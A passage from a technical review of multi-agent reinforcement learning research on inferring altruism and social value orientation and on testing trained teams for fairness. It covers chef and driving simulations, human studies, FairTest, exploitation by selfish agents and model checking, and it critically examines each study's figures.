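| PORP, one pair | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | not applicable | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With demonstrations from all three pairs, PORP's partners had almost the same effect on the other chef as the ideal partner did, at every altruism level. This is the study's most useful result because none of the recorded chefs had shown any altruism, so a method that only copied them would have had no generous behaviour to learn from.

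MAMQL's partners did not become more helpful when their altruism level was raised, and in some cases the other chef's return fell. A partner can be generous only according to its estimate of what the other chef wants. Suppose a chef blocks the pot out of spite, and a method infers that the chef enjoys blocking. A partner built to be kind might then make room for more blocking, although the chef would benefit more from another delivered soup.

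Behaviour cloning had the largest error in the other chef's return, even though it matched the ideal partner's actions better than MAMQL or PORP with one pair did.

The result for λ itself is less convincing. If guessing again covers the range from −5 to 5, PORP's error of 0.008 means a typical miss of at least 0.26, which is wider than the range the chefs' levels came from. In that case, always answering λ = 0 would have been more accurate. The kitchen experiment does support the claim that the method can recover the chefs' own rewards and use them with a new λ.

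The new partners also had an easier job than the setting suggests, because the remaining chef pursued only its own reward in the final test instead of keeping its antisocial tendency. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a generous partner would do with a chef that still gained from the partner's failures.

These experiments all used simulated agents, and the methods were given the rules of the game, including the probability of every state change. The agents knew each other's own rewards from the start and had stopped learning. An observer of real colleagues would have none of these advantages, because people find out what others like over time and adjust their behaviour. The extensions that Villin and Dimitrakakis list as not yet attempted include agents that are still learning and altruism that depends on past events.

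Scale is another obstacle. The kitchen has few enough states for the program to handle each one separately, but it was still too large for DRP and for PORP with the QRE imitation gap. Villin and Dimitrakakis deliberately avoided neural networks, which larger environments would require.

### Altruism under the name of fairness

*Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, uses the same formula but calls λ "fairness". The 2026 conference version calls it "altruism", which is more accurate because an agent with λ = 1 prefers the unequal payoffs (3, 9) to the equal payoffs (5, 5), whether it receives the 3 or the 9. An agent at 45° under the projection form has the same preference.

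The workshop paper's kitchen experiment had three agents with levels of 0, 0.5 and 1. From the worse-off position, their scores would be:

| λ | (3, 9) | (5, 5) | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | none |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | (3, 9) |

The agent with the lowest "fairness" is the only one that would choose the even split here. From the better-off position, all three agents would choose (3, 9). The label could seriously mislead someone who used the method to identify which team members would share evenly.

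A single λ can't represent inequity aversion either. In a two-player game, an inequity-averse agent behaves as if λ were positive when it is ahead and negative when it is behind. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, for example, it behaves as if λ were 1.5 when ahead and −0.5 when behind. A method that assumes a fixed λ would have to fit a compromise between the two values, which would describe neither case correctly.

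The workshop experiments were also simpler in other respects. All agents shared the same own reward, and the kitchen had 390 states. With two agents, the error in λ was 1.16, worse than guessing, even after 3,072 recorded episodes. Adding a third agent reduced it to 0.46. This supports the argument for varied groups, although an error of 0.46 is still nearly half of what guessing would produce. (These are average absolute errors, whereas the 2026 figures are squared, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

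The workshop paper also reports that, on random games with only five states, PORP took about 18 minutes to run with the policy stability gap and almost two hours with a gap based on best responses. DRP took half an hour.

### Learning what groups of people value

A system can resolve some of the ambiguity in behaviour by asking questions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) show each agent pairs of recorded episodes. They ask which episode was better according to a single value, such as safety, and which the agent prefers overall. The answers separate what a value means from how much the agent cares about it, which an observer would otherwise have to disentangle from behaviour alone.

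The method assumes that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. It therefore learns one reward for each value, shared by everyone, and a set of weights for each group of like-minded agents. If two values have weights w and 1 − w, an episode's overall score is

w · (score on the first value) + (1 − w) · (score on the second)

Suppose one action scores 3 on the first value and 9 on the second, while another scores 5 on both. These numbers are scores on two values, not returns for two agents. A group that weights the values equally scores the actions at 6 and 5, and the model predicts that its members will prefer the first action 73% of the time. A group that puts a weight of w = 0.8 on the first value scores them at 4.2 and 5, and the model predicts that its members will prefer the first action only 31% of the time.

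After a first estimate from a fixed set of comparisons, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current policies to produce new episodes, and asks a random selection of agents to compare them.
2. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict the agent's answers.
3. It adjusts the rewards for each value and the weights of each group to fit the answers better.
4. It trains a policy that can follow any set of weights, so that each group gets behaviour suited to it.

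Fewer groups make a simpler description of the society but fit individual members less well. The algorithm searches for a compromise by rewarding accurate predictions and, to a lesser extent, groups that disagree clearly with each other.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose weights they had set themselves. In one environment, firefighters balance following professional practice against saving lives above all else, and in the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The table compares the new method with an earlier one that assigns agents to groups only after training, and with a version that learns from the fixed comparisons alone. The percentages are the share of new comparisons on which the group's preference matches the agent's.

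| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| Planted sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found by the new method | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Agreement, new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Agreement, grouping after training | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Agreement, fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The agreement scores for the firefighters understate the importance of the new episodes in step 1. The version without them predicted over 90% of the comparisons there, but policies trained on its rewards performed terribly. The fixed comparisons came from ordinary and random behaviour, so they gave little guidance about the episodes a policy would produce once it started to optimise the learned reward.

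In the car environment, the method merged 14 planted sets of weights into about five groups and still predicted most answers. Merging may disadvantage agents with unusual priorities, because their group's policy follows the majority. The method also learned safety better than comfort. It matched the agents' judgements of which episode was safer in 88% of comparisons, but of which was more comfortable in only 75%.

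These weights describe how much someone cares about safety or comfort, so they are not social preferences in the sense of λ. The simulated agents also judged episodes without having to share an environment with one another. The research group has applied an earlier version of the method to real-world data, but only for single decisions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the new version would have to work with fewer questions before anyone could use it in practice.

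### Choosing a social angle for a driver

After a system finds several kinds of preference in its data, someone must still decide which of them it should act on. Koev's master's thesis on driving, written at Delft University of Technology, starts from this problem. Traffic recordings include both considerate and aggressive drivers, and ordinary IRL fits a single reward to all of them. The result may be an arbitrary average or a copy of whichever style dominates. Sorting the drivers into types avoids this, but it doesn't determine which type a new car should follow.

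Koev lets the designer choose a social value orientation angle in advance. The target reward is

cos(angle) · own reward + sin(angle) · social impact

IQ-Learn then learns from all the demonstrations, with a penalty that grows as its recovered reward moves away from this target. The car is meant to learn how to drive from all the demonstrators and how to treat others from the designer, so the thesis does not infer anyone's angle.

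Social impact replaces the other drivers' rewards in the usual formula. It is positive when the car gives way to approaching traffic and negative when the car forces others to brake. It is zero far from the junction, so a car gets no credit for benefits to other drivers that it did not cause.

The demonstrations came from synthetic drivers trained at 0°, 45° and 90°, in equal proportions. In a junction on a 7×7 grid, the same mixed data produced clearly different cars:

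| Target | Measured angle | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary IQ-Learn) | 152° | Stops and never crosses |
| 0° | −42° | Rushes through without giving way |
| 45° | 39° | Gives way when traffic is close |
| 90° | 152° | Stops and never crosses |

The penalty changed behaviour for the targets of 0° and 45°. At 90° the car behaved exactly as it would have without a penalty, so that result is not evidence that the method can produce altruism. The behaviour still follows from the target, because at 90° the car's own arrival has no value and it earns a small reward at every step for waiting while others approach. An angle above 90° means the car's own reward was negative.

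The target and measured angles can differ even if the method works perfectly, although Koev treats a close match between them as a sign of success. The target sets how much weight the car gives to other drivers' outcomes, and the measured angle describes those outcomes. A car with a 0° target gives them no weight, and if its quickest route forces other drivers to brake, its measured angle will be negative.

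Koev reports that the method also steered behaviour in a more realistic simulator with continuous movement and reactive traffic. The unregularised car collided in 18% of episodes there, ran out of time in 58% and reached its destination in only 24%. The synthetic drivers made it possible to check the results against a known intention, which recordings of real traffic don't provide.

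## Evidence from human players and drivers

Most studies in this field, like Koev's thesis, test simulated agents with other simulated agents. A few use people instead, either asking them what it is like to play with agents that have a social preference or trying to infer their own social preferences from how they drive or play.

### Playing Coins with selfish and considerate agents

For their 2022 study, McKee and colleagues recruited 501 people in the United States to play Coins with agents trained at angles of 0° and 45°. Each type of agent came in a steady version and a clumsy version, which replaced half of its actions with random ones.

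The work consisted of three experiments. In the first, 101 people played with all four agents over twelve one-minute rounds and earned $0.10 per point. After each round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed, and after every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second experiment repeated this with 99 new people, under rules that never subtracted points. In the third, 301 people each played one round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. They then played the round they chose, so the experiment measured their behavior as well as their stated preferences.

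Participants in the first experiment rated the 45° agents as warmer than the selfish agents, with average scores of 2.52 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also preferred the 45° agents. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it took fewer of their coins.

Participants might simply have liked the agents they scored well with. To test this, McKee and colleagues compared how well different kinds of information accounted for people's preferences, shown in the table on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The third column uses a different formula, so its values can't be compared with the others.

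| Information used | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the person met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The person's own score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Participants' impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than scores did in all three experiments, though scores also mattered. Perceived warmth accounted for most of this predictive power. When two agents seemed equally warm, participants in the first two experiments slightly preferred the one that seemed less competent. In the third, perceived competence made no clear difference.

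The comparison puts scores at some disadvantage. The screen showed only the three most recent coin pickups and no running total, so participants may not have known how well they had done with each agent. The new rules also made the score a worse measure of harm. An agent that takes ten coins of each colour lowers the participant's score by 20 points under the original rules but raises it by 20 under the new ones. An agent that takes only ten coins of its own colour also raises it by 20 under the new rules, so the participant's score differs between the two agents only through the coins that the second agent leaves for them.

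The link between warmth and preference is also uncertain because the same people rated the agents and then stated their preferences moments later, so someone annoyed by an agent could have marked it down on both. The evidence for an effect of the angle is stronger because the researchers set the angle. People in this game preferred a partner at 45° to a selfish one, but with only two angles tested, we can't tell which angle they would like best.

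People may like an agent partly because they can exploit it, so an agent's popularity doesn't show that the game was fair. Some participants wrote that they had taken coins from the considerate agents because it was easy, and that they felt bad about it.

### Estimating a driver's angle during a merge

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) inferred human drivers' social value orientation angles from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. They studied 92 cases in which a car merged from an on-ramp into a congested lane.

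Their model assumes that each driver maximises the projection form of SVO, with rewards learned from the same collection of recordings. For each candidate angle, the program calculates how the two cars would move if both drivers responded as well as possible to each other, then compares these paths with what the cars actually did. It treats the angle whose paths fit best as the most likely, and updates the estimate as it observes more of the merge.

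Schwarting and colleagues tested whether this helps by predicting the cars' positions with four models. Each model's error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the simplest model's average.

| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars are obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all at 0° | 0.95 |
| Drivers respond to each other, best constant angle | 0.82 |
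| Drivers respond to each other, angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

The paper's main result is a 25% reduction in error, but part of that comes simply from modeling drivers as responding to each other. Estimating the angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the model in which everyone is selfish. This is still a considerable improvement, and it was measured on real drivers who did not know about the model.

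It is less clear that the estimated number is a social preference. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the second driver appears selfish after two seconds, more prosocial after five, and selfish again once the other car is in the lane. The estimate rises as the driver drops back to make room, so it describes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Any adjustable number that raised or lowered the model's predicted braking could improve its accuracy in a similar way. A stronger test would estimate a driver's angle in one encounter and use it to predict what the same driver does in another.

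In a simulation in the same paper, the researchers set the other driver's angle to 80° and compared the estimate with it. The estimate was unreliable while the cars were far apart, settled close to 80° when they had to negotiate the merge, and drifted away again afterwards. The real driver's return to selfishness after the merge may therefore partly reflect a lack of evidence once the two cars had stopped affecting each other.

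Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002). This difference may come more from the situation than from the drivers' personalities. A driver whose lane is about to end has to push in, but the same person might let someone else in a minute later.

### Learning altruism from people in a kitchen

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, inferred rewards from people playing a cooking game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, and chose these groups because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist. Each participant cooked onion soup next to another chef, not knowing it was a program. The chef on the left had a shorter walk to the onions and could help the other by leaving onions on a counter between the two kitchens.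 Helping took time away from making soup.

Participants played three one-minute rounds. They had the easy side in the first and third rounds and the hard side in the second. In the second round, half played with a program that shared onions and half with one that never did.

In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. This gap was smaller than the spread within each group, and it was statistically significant only in the first round. Gender was also related to sharing, and 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. In a preprint of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in how much people shared. An agent that learned a group's average would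 therefore be poor at predicting how much a particular member shares.

The researchers then cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Players chose the counter in 476 sequences. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to fit one reward function to each group's sequences. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef's having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants.

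Oliveira and colleagues tested whether these rewards carry over to new situations. In each of six altered kitchens, the reward learned from Latino participants gave sharing more weight, relative to cooking, than the reward learned from White participants. They also tested the rewards in a different game, where an agent with a regular salary decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. They translated the rewards by hand, so that "the other agent has an onion" became "the other agent has money". The agent with the "Latino" reward donated more often.

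That outcome follows almost directly from the learned rewards, since an agent that earns 0.27 whenever the other has money has more reason to donate than one that earns 0.08. The test shows that a learned reward can drive behaviour in a new game once someone has decided which parts of the two games correspond, but not that people carry their altruism from one game to the other, because no people played the donation game or the altered kitchens. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the agents with people from both groups in the donation game.

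### Simulated humans in human-robot research

Some recent research on human-robot value alignment uses simulated humans instead of real ones. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues study a robot that must infer what its partner wants while the two gather ingredients or move around a grid. The simulated human is a program that follows the β formula, tracks what the robot currently believes, and acts to correct those beliefs.

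This lets researchers measure how strongly the robot believes in the true preference, and Li and colleagues report that their method did better on this measure than three earlier ones. They also varied β, which sets how consistently the simulated human chooses well. When β was 0.5, the robot never settled on an answer. When it was 10, the robot and the human came to agree about the robot's beliefs sooner than when it was 5, but the robot ended up less sure of the true preference, perhaps because a nearly perfect player does less to teach. Testing whether real people teach robots this way would require human participants.

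Other recent work does recruit people. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) gave participants a nine-item SVO test and asked whether they agreed with statements about themselves, for example that they would make personal sacrifices to help others. Such answers measure people's orientation without fitting a model to their play.

### Judging an estimate without a true value

Villin and Dimitrakakis could calculate the error in their estimates of simulated chefs' altruism because they had set each chef's level themselves. A person has no known altruism level to compare with an estimate, and their altruism may change from one minute to the next. Researchers can only check whether an estimate predicts what the person does, whether it agrees with a questionnaire, or whether people accept an agent built on it.

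A model can predict a player's choices well even if it assumes the wrong motive. Suppose a player who would get 3 in the split (3, 9) chooses (5, 5) instead. A selfish player would do this, and so would a mild altruist with λ below 1/2 or someone who dislikes inequality. Their choices differ only when the player would get the 9. A selfish player and a mild altruist would then keep it, while someone with a strong enough dislike of being ahead would still choose (5, 5). Recorded traffic and play may contain few situations that separate these motives.

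Questionnaires and behaviour-based estimates may not measure the same thing. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists both as ways to measure SVO, but scores on the test by Murphy and colleagues are fairly stable, whereas the angles Schwarting and colleagues estimated for drivers could change within seconds. The highway recordings came without questionnaires, and Oliveira and colleagues measured only behaviour, so neither study can show whether people with high estimates would also score high on a test.

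Findings on acceptance have been more consistent where researchers measured it in two ways. In the Coins experiments, perceived warmth predicted both which partners people said they preferred and whether they chose to play another round. But people were judging an agent's behaviour, and they could enjoy playing with an agent that had completely misread their values. The study also reverses the usual problem of inferring a person's angle, because the agents, unlike people, did have a true angle. The warmth ratings show that participants could tell 0° from 45° after a minute of play.

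### From one game to another

A designer who fits an altruism weight in one game and uses it elsewhere assumes that a person's preference carries over between settings. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies that offer some support for this assumption. In these studies, people with prosocial scores negotiated more considerately, volunteered more, gave more to charity and did more for the environment. These activities have little in common with dividing money in a laboratory, so the same tendency seems to influence all of them.

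The tendency can be weak, though. The angle that Murphy and colleagues measured explained little of the variation in people's cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though that game also involves dividing payoffs with a stranger.

The same people also behave differently in different circumstances. In the cooking game, participants who had received onions in the second round shared about twice as many per soup in the third round as in the first, while those who had received none shared about as much as before. One minute with a generous partner was enough to change the estimate. Oliveira and colleagues also mention Cronk's research on Maasai men in East Africa, who played an economic trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local form of gift-giving. Even within driving, *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that no measure of social preference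 works across traffic scenarios.

These findings are compatible if people have a modest general tendency to be more or less prosocial, but the situation strongly influences any single act. In that case, a weight fitted to one minute of cooking may indicate how groups differ on average across many activities, but it would poorly predict how one person drives. To measure how well it predicts driving, researchers would need to observe the same people in both activities.

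## Searching trained teams for unfair behaviour

A team of agents can also share fairly under the conditions researchers tested and unfairly elsewhere. Suppose two agents get (5, 5) in 99 episodes out of 100 and (0, 10) in the other one. Their average returns are (4.95, 5.05), which looks almost perfectly fair. If the unfair episode happens whenever the river starts unusually dirty, it will be rare in training but might happen every day at a dirtier river.

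The average also covers only agents that trained together, so it doesn't show how they would share with a new member or with a teammate that started pursuing only its own reward.

### Jain's index as a test of fairness

FairTest, the program by Wang and Xie, searches for single episodes in which a trained team divides its rewards unevenly. It measures evenness with Jain's index:

Jain's index = (sum of returns)² / (N · sum of squared returns)

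The index is 100/(2 · 50) = 1 for (5, 5) and 144/(2 · 90) = 0.8 for (3, 9). An episode is a fairness failure if its index is at or below a threshold, which Wang and Xie set to 0.80 in two of their games and 0.67 in the third. The split (3, 9) just fails at 0.80 and passes at any lower threshold, even though one agent gets three times as much as the other.

The index has other flaws. Returns of (1, 1, 10) and (−1, −1, −10) both score 0.47, so the score doesn't show whether one agent is favoured or neglected. The score also changes when every return shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 100 from each return in the second example gives (−101, −101, −110), which scores 0.998 even though the gaps are the same. In one of the test games, three predators chase a prey and lose reward in proportion to their distance from it. A team that stays close to the prey can therefore fail the test, while a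 team that trails far behind passes with the same gaps in return.

The index also depends on team size. If one of N agents gets nothing and the others share equally, the index is (N − 1)/N, which is 0.67 for three agents but 0.9 for ten. At a threshold of 0.80, the test would miss this case in any team of six or more. Wang and Xie tested only teams of three.

### How the search works

The search uses three scores and tries to make each as low as possible:

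- Measured fairness is Jain's index for a completed episode.
- Predicted fairness is the probability that the episode is fair, according to a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. It bases this estimate on the situations the agents met and the rewards they collected.
- The third score reflects decision uncertainty. The program turns an agent's estimated action values into probabilities, then adds up their squares. Two equally good actions score 0.5, while a 90–10 preference scores 0.82. A low score means that a small disturbance could change what the agents do.

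One round of the search proceeds as follows:

1. Run the trained team 7,500 times. Keep 1,500 episodes, preferring those with low predicted fairness and high uncertainty.
2. Create new episodes by crossover. This cuts two episodes at a point where the team is in a similar situation and swaps their endings.
3. Create more by mutation. This returns to a random step of an episode, multiplies the agents' positions and speeds by random factors, and lets the team play on.
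4. Filter the new episodes as in step 1, then use all three scores to select the next population from the old and new episodes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been three generations.

A full run has three rounds. A spliced episode may be impossible in the game, so after the search the program runs it to check. Only an episode that the team has actually played can count as a failure.

The predicted score adds less than its accuracy suggests, because the classifier's inputs include each agent's total reward, and those totals determine Jain's index exactly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.997 for one of the predator teams with these inputs and 0.882 without any reward information.

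### What FairTest found

Wang and Xie tested teams in Predator-Prey, in Spread (where agents must cover three landmarks) and in a foraging game where some food can be collected only by agents with enough combined skill. They trained each team with either QMIX or IQL, in which every agent learns independently. Neither algorithm had a fairness objective, so the results don't show how well teams trained for fairness would do.

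They compared FairTest with four other methods over ten runs each. The table gives the average number of failures per run for FairTest and the two strongest competitors, random testing and GMT, which generates unusual starting states. The other two, MASTest and STARLA, never came first among the four competitors.

| Game and algorithm | Random testing | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
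| Spread, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Predator-Prey, IQL | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Predator-Prey, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 1,931 |

On average, FairTest found 221% more failures than the strongest competitor. Wang and Xie say that every method had the same budget of 18,000 episodes per run, but FairTest cannot have found 20,592 failures in 18,000 episodes. The budget probably counts only the twelve populations of 1,500 episodes in each run and omits the 22,500 episodes that the program generates in step 1. FairTest would then have had up to 40,500 episodes, or 2.25 times as many as the others. If GMT's failure count grew in proportion, GMT would beat FairTest in Spread, and FairTest would keep a smaller lead in the other two games.

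The filter accounts for most of the gain. For the IQL team in Predator-Prey, the search found 908 failures with no guidance, 1,046 with the three scores, and 4,523 when it also filtered the episodes. The filter is also the part of the method that uses the extra episodes.

Random testing gives a rough idea of how common unfairness is. It found failures in about 0.5% of episodes in Spread, 2% to 5% in Predator-Prey and 26% in the foraging game. The foraging figure may partly reflect differences in ability, since one forager has twice the skill level of the other two.

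Many of the failures may resemble one another, because a mutated episode shares its beginning with the original. Wang and Xie therefore also measured how much of the game's state space the failures passed through. In Predator-Prey with IQL, FairTest's failures covered 89% of it, compared with 57% for random testing. In Spread with QMIX, GMT found fewer failures than FairTest, but they covered more of the state space (53% against 44%).

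Wang and Xie acknowledge that a badly chosen threshold would skew the comparison, and that their results may not transfer beyond the three games and two algorithms they tested. They also note that Jain's index ignores the size of rewards, which they consider a separate question from fairness. Mutation can also put agents in positions they would never reach by themselves, so some of the failures might not occur in normal use.

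Even a long search can miss rare failures. If one episode in 100,000 were unfair, a search of 18,000 random episodes would have an 84% chance of finding no unfair ones. A guided search should do better, but nobody can say by how much without knowing where the unfair episodes are.

### One agent that stops sharing

FairTest assumes that every agent keeps to its trained policy. If one agent doesn't, a fair team may be easy to exploit, because agents that hold back for the worst-off leave more for anyone who takes. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, measured this in a simple game where six agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. Each agent either claims the unit or yields:

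- If one agent claims, it gets the whole unit.
- If several agents claim, they lose a fraction c of the unit and split the rest equally.
- If nobody claims, the rules give the unit to the agent that has the least.

Savcı trained teams with three existing approaches to fairness, froze their policies and trained a new selfish agent to exploit each team. The exploitation score is the selfish agent's share of everything the agents received, divided by an equal share. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means the selfish agent took everything. The ranges cover values of c from 0.3 to 0.9.

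| Team | Resource delivered when all cooperate | Exploitation score |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gini welfare | 100% | 6.0 |
| Fair-efficient reward (after Jiang and Lu) | 68–98% | 3.0–6.0 |
| Self- and team-oriented networks (after Zimmer and colleagues) | 10–70% | 1.0 |
| Savcı's method, CAN | 98% | 1.2–1.5 |
| Central allocator that serves the neediest | 100% | 1.0 |

The team trained on Gini welfare learned to yield every time. This works perfectly when every agent yields, because the rules then give each unit to the neediest agent, but if a single agent claims, it gets everything. The team with self- and team-oriented networks learned to claim every time, which left nothing to exploit but destroyed up to 90% of the resource. The third team varied between these extremes. Savcı doesn't mention giving the third team Jiang and Lu's controller, so this may not be a fair test of their method.

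### Contesting the selfish agent

Savcı's solution is for cooperators to claim too, but only when someone is exploiting them. When a cooperator and a selfish agent both claim, each gets (1 − c)/2. If c is 0.5, the cooperator gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and the selfish agent gets 0.25 instead of 1. The cooperator therefore gains by claiming as long as c is below 1, though at c = 0.9 it gets only 0.05.

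Cooperators trained with CAN see how much each agent has collected and how often it has claimed, so they can adjust to the number of selfish agents. They learn to raise their average return minus the standard deviation of their returns, which rewards stopping exploitation and sharing evenly. In each of six training rounds, they practise against a pool of selfish agents, and then a new selfish agent learns to exploit them and joins the pool.

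This worked well against selfish agents that learn. At c = 0.5 and c = 0.9, these agents learned to claim almost nothing for the first three quarters of an episode, then claimed in about 65% of the remaining steps, when the others had little time to respond. The team still received 83% to 96% of the resource with such an agent present.

An agent that claims at every step is harder to stop because it doesn't respond to being contested. CAN's exploitation score, taken as the worse of its results against the two kinds of selfish agent, was 1.28 at c = 0.3, 1.72 at 0.5, 2.29 at 0.7 and 3.93 at 0.9. Savcı's target for this stricter test was a score of at most 1.6, with at least 95% of the resource delivered when everyone cooperates. CAN met this target only at c = 0.3.

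The score measures shares, so it may not show which agents lose or how much. Under Savcı's approximation for a team that reacts late and then contests every step, a score of 3.93 would mean that the selfish agent had the resource to itself for about 16 steps. Together, the six agents would get about 24 units instead of 100. The selfish agent would have 16 of them, roughly what it would have received by cooperating, and the other five would share the remaining 8.

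Savcı also gave the three earlier approaches the same training against selfish agents. At c = 0.9 their scores in the stricter test were between 4.07 and 4.76, not much worse than CAN's. Savcı attributes the difference to CAN's objective, but CAN also uses a different kind of neural network. In a separate test with equal training, replacing only CAN's network with a simpler one raised its exploitation score from 1.57 to 1.78, so the network may explain some of the difference.

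The defence has other limits. In a team of 24, CAN's policy for six agents had a score of 1.85 at c = 0.3 but 8.8 at c = 0.9, because a single selfish agent is harder to notice in a larger team. In a team of 48, the cooperators barely reacted for the first 30 steps. When the number of selfish agents grew in proportion to the team, the policy worked about as well as in the original team, or better. Changing the rules mattered more. When the richest claimer always won, a poor cooperator gained nothing by contesting, and the score rose to about 5.5.

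This evidence comes from one researcher's preprint on small abstract games, but it shows that a team's fairness when everyone cooperates can be almost useless for predicting its fairness when one agent doesn't.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

The Melting Pot 2.0 partners in the study by Madhushani and colleagues include more kinds of stranger than just selfish agents, but the researchers scored the tested agent only on its own earnings. An agent that earned 9 while a generous stranger earned 3 would score higher than one that earned 5 while the stranger also earned 5. To test fairness, researchers would also have to record what the stranger earned.

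Savcı's larger teams don't fill this gap, because their cooperators all follow the same policy. An agent that shares well with any number of copies of itself may still treat a newcomer as selfish, and compete with it, because the newcomer is slower or signals its intentions differently.

### Calculating over every possible episode

Model checking replaces sampled episodes with a calculation over all of them. The user writes down every state of a game and the probability of every change of state, and the program computes what the players can achieve. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added a fairness criterion to one such program, PRISM-games. Among all equilibria, it looks for the one with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off players' expected returns. (In other work on verification, "fairness"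 often means that a process which is ready to run again and again eventually gets its turn.)

One of their examples has three cars at a crossing. A car scores 5 for crossing safely and −5 for waiting while others cross. If all three wait, each scores −10, and an accident scores far lower. In the equilibrium with the highest total, the first and third cars cross while the second waits, scoring (5, −5, 5). If the cars can follow a shared random signal, the fairest equilibrium is a coin flip between this and the reverse, where only the second car crosses, so every car has an expected score of 0. Without a signal, the fairest equilibrium has the cars wait nearly all the time, scoring about (−9.3, −9.9, −9.3). The gap between their scores is as small as it can be without a signal, but every car does worse than in the first equilibrium.

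The program can handle only small games. In a model of users sending messages over a shared channel, it found the fairest equilibrium with a shared signal in about two minutes for three users and 107,799 states. With five users and 1.8 million states, it failed to finish within two hours, though it found the equilibrium with the highest total in 82 minutes. The program also ran out of time on a game with three mobile phones and just 42,156 states, so size isn't the only obstacle. Without a shared signal, it can search for the fairest equilibrium only in two-player games.

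Model checking normally requires exact probabilities, which designers rarely know. In more recent work on the same program, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lets users give a range for each probability and guarantees results for the worst case within those ranges. When players have separate goals, the method covers two players and selects the equilibrium with the highest worst-case total. If (3, 9) and (5, 5) were both equilibria with no uncertainty in their outcomes, it would choose (3, 9).

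Both studies compute strategies for a game instead of checking agents that have already learned. Checking a trained team should be easier in one respect, since its policies are fixed and the program would only have to calculate their consequences. But the program would still need a model of the whole game. In Clean Up, 20 spots that can each hold an apple or be empty allow more than a million combinations, before counting the waste in the river or the positions of five agents.
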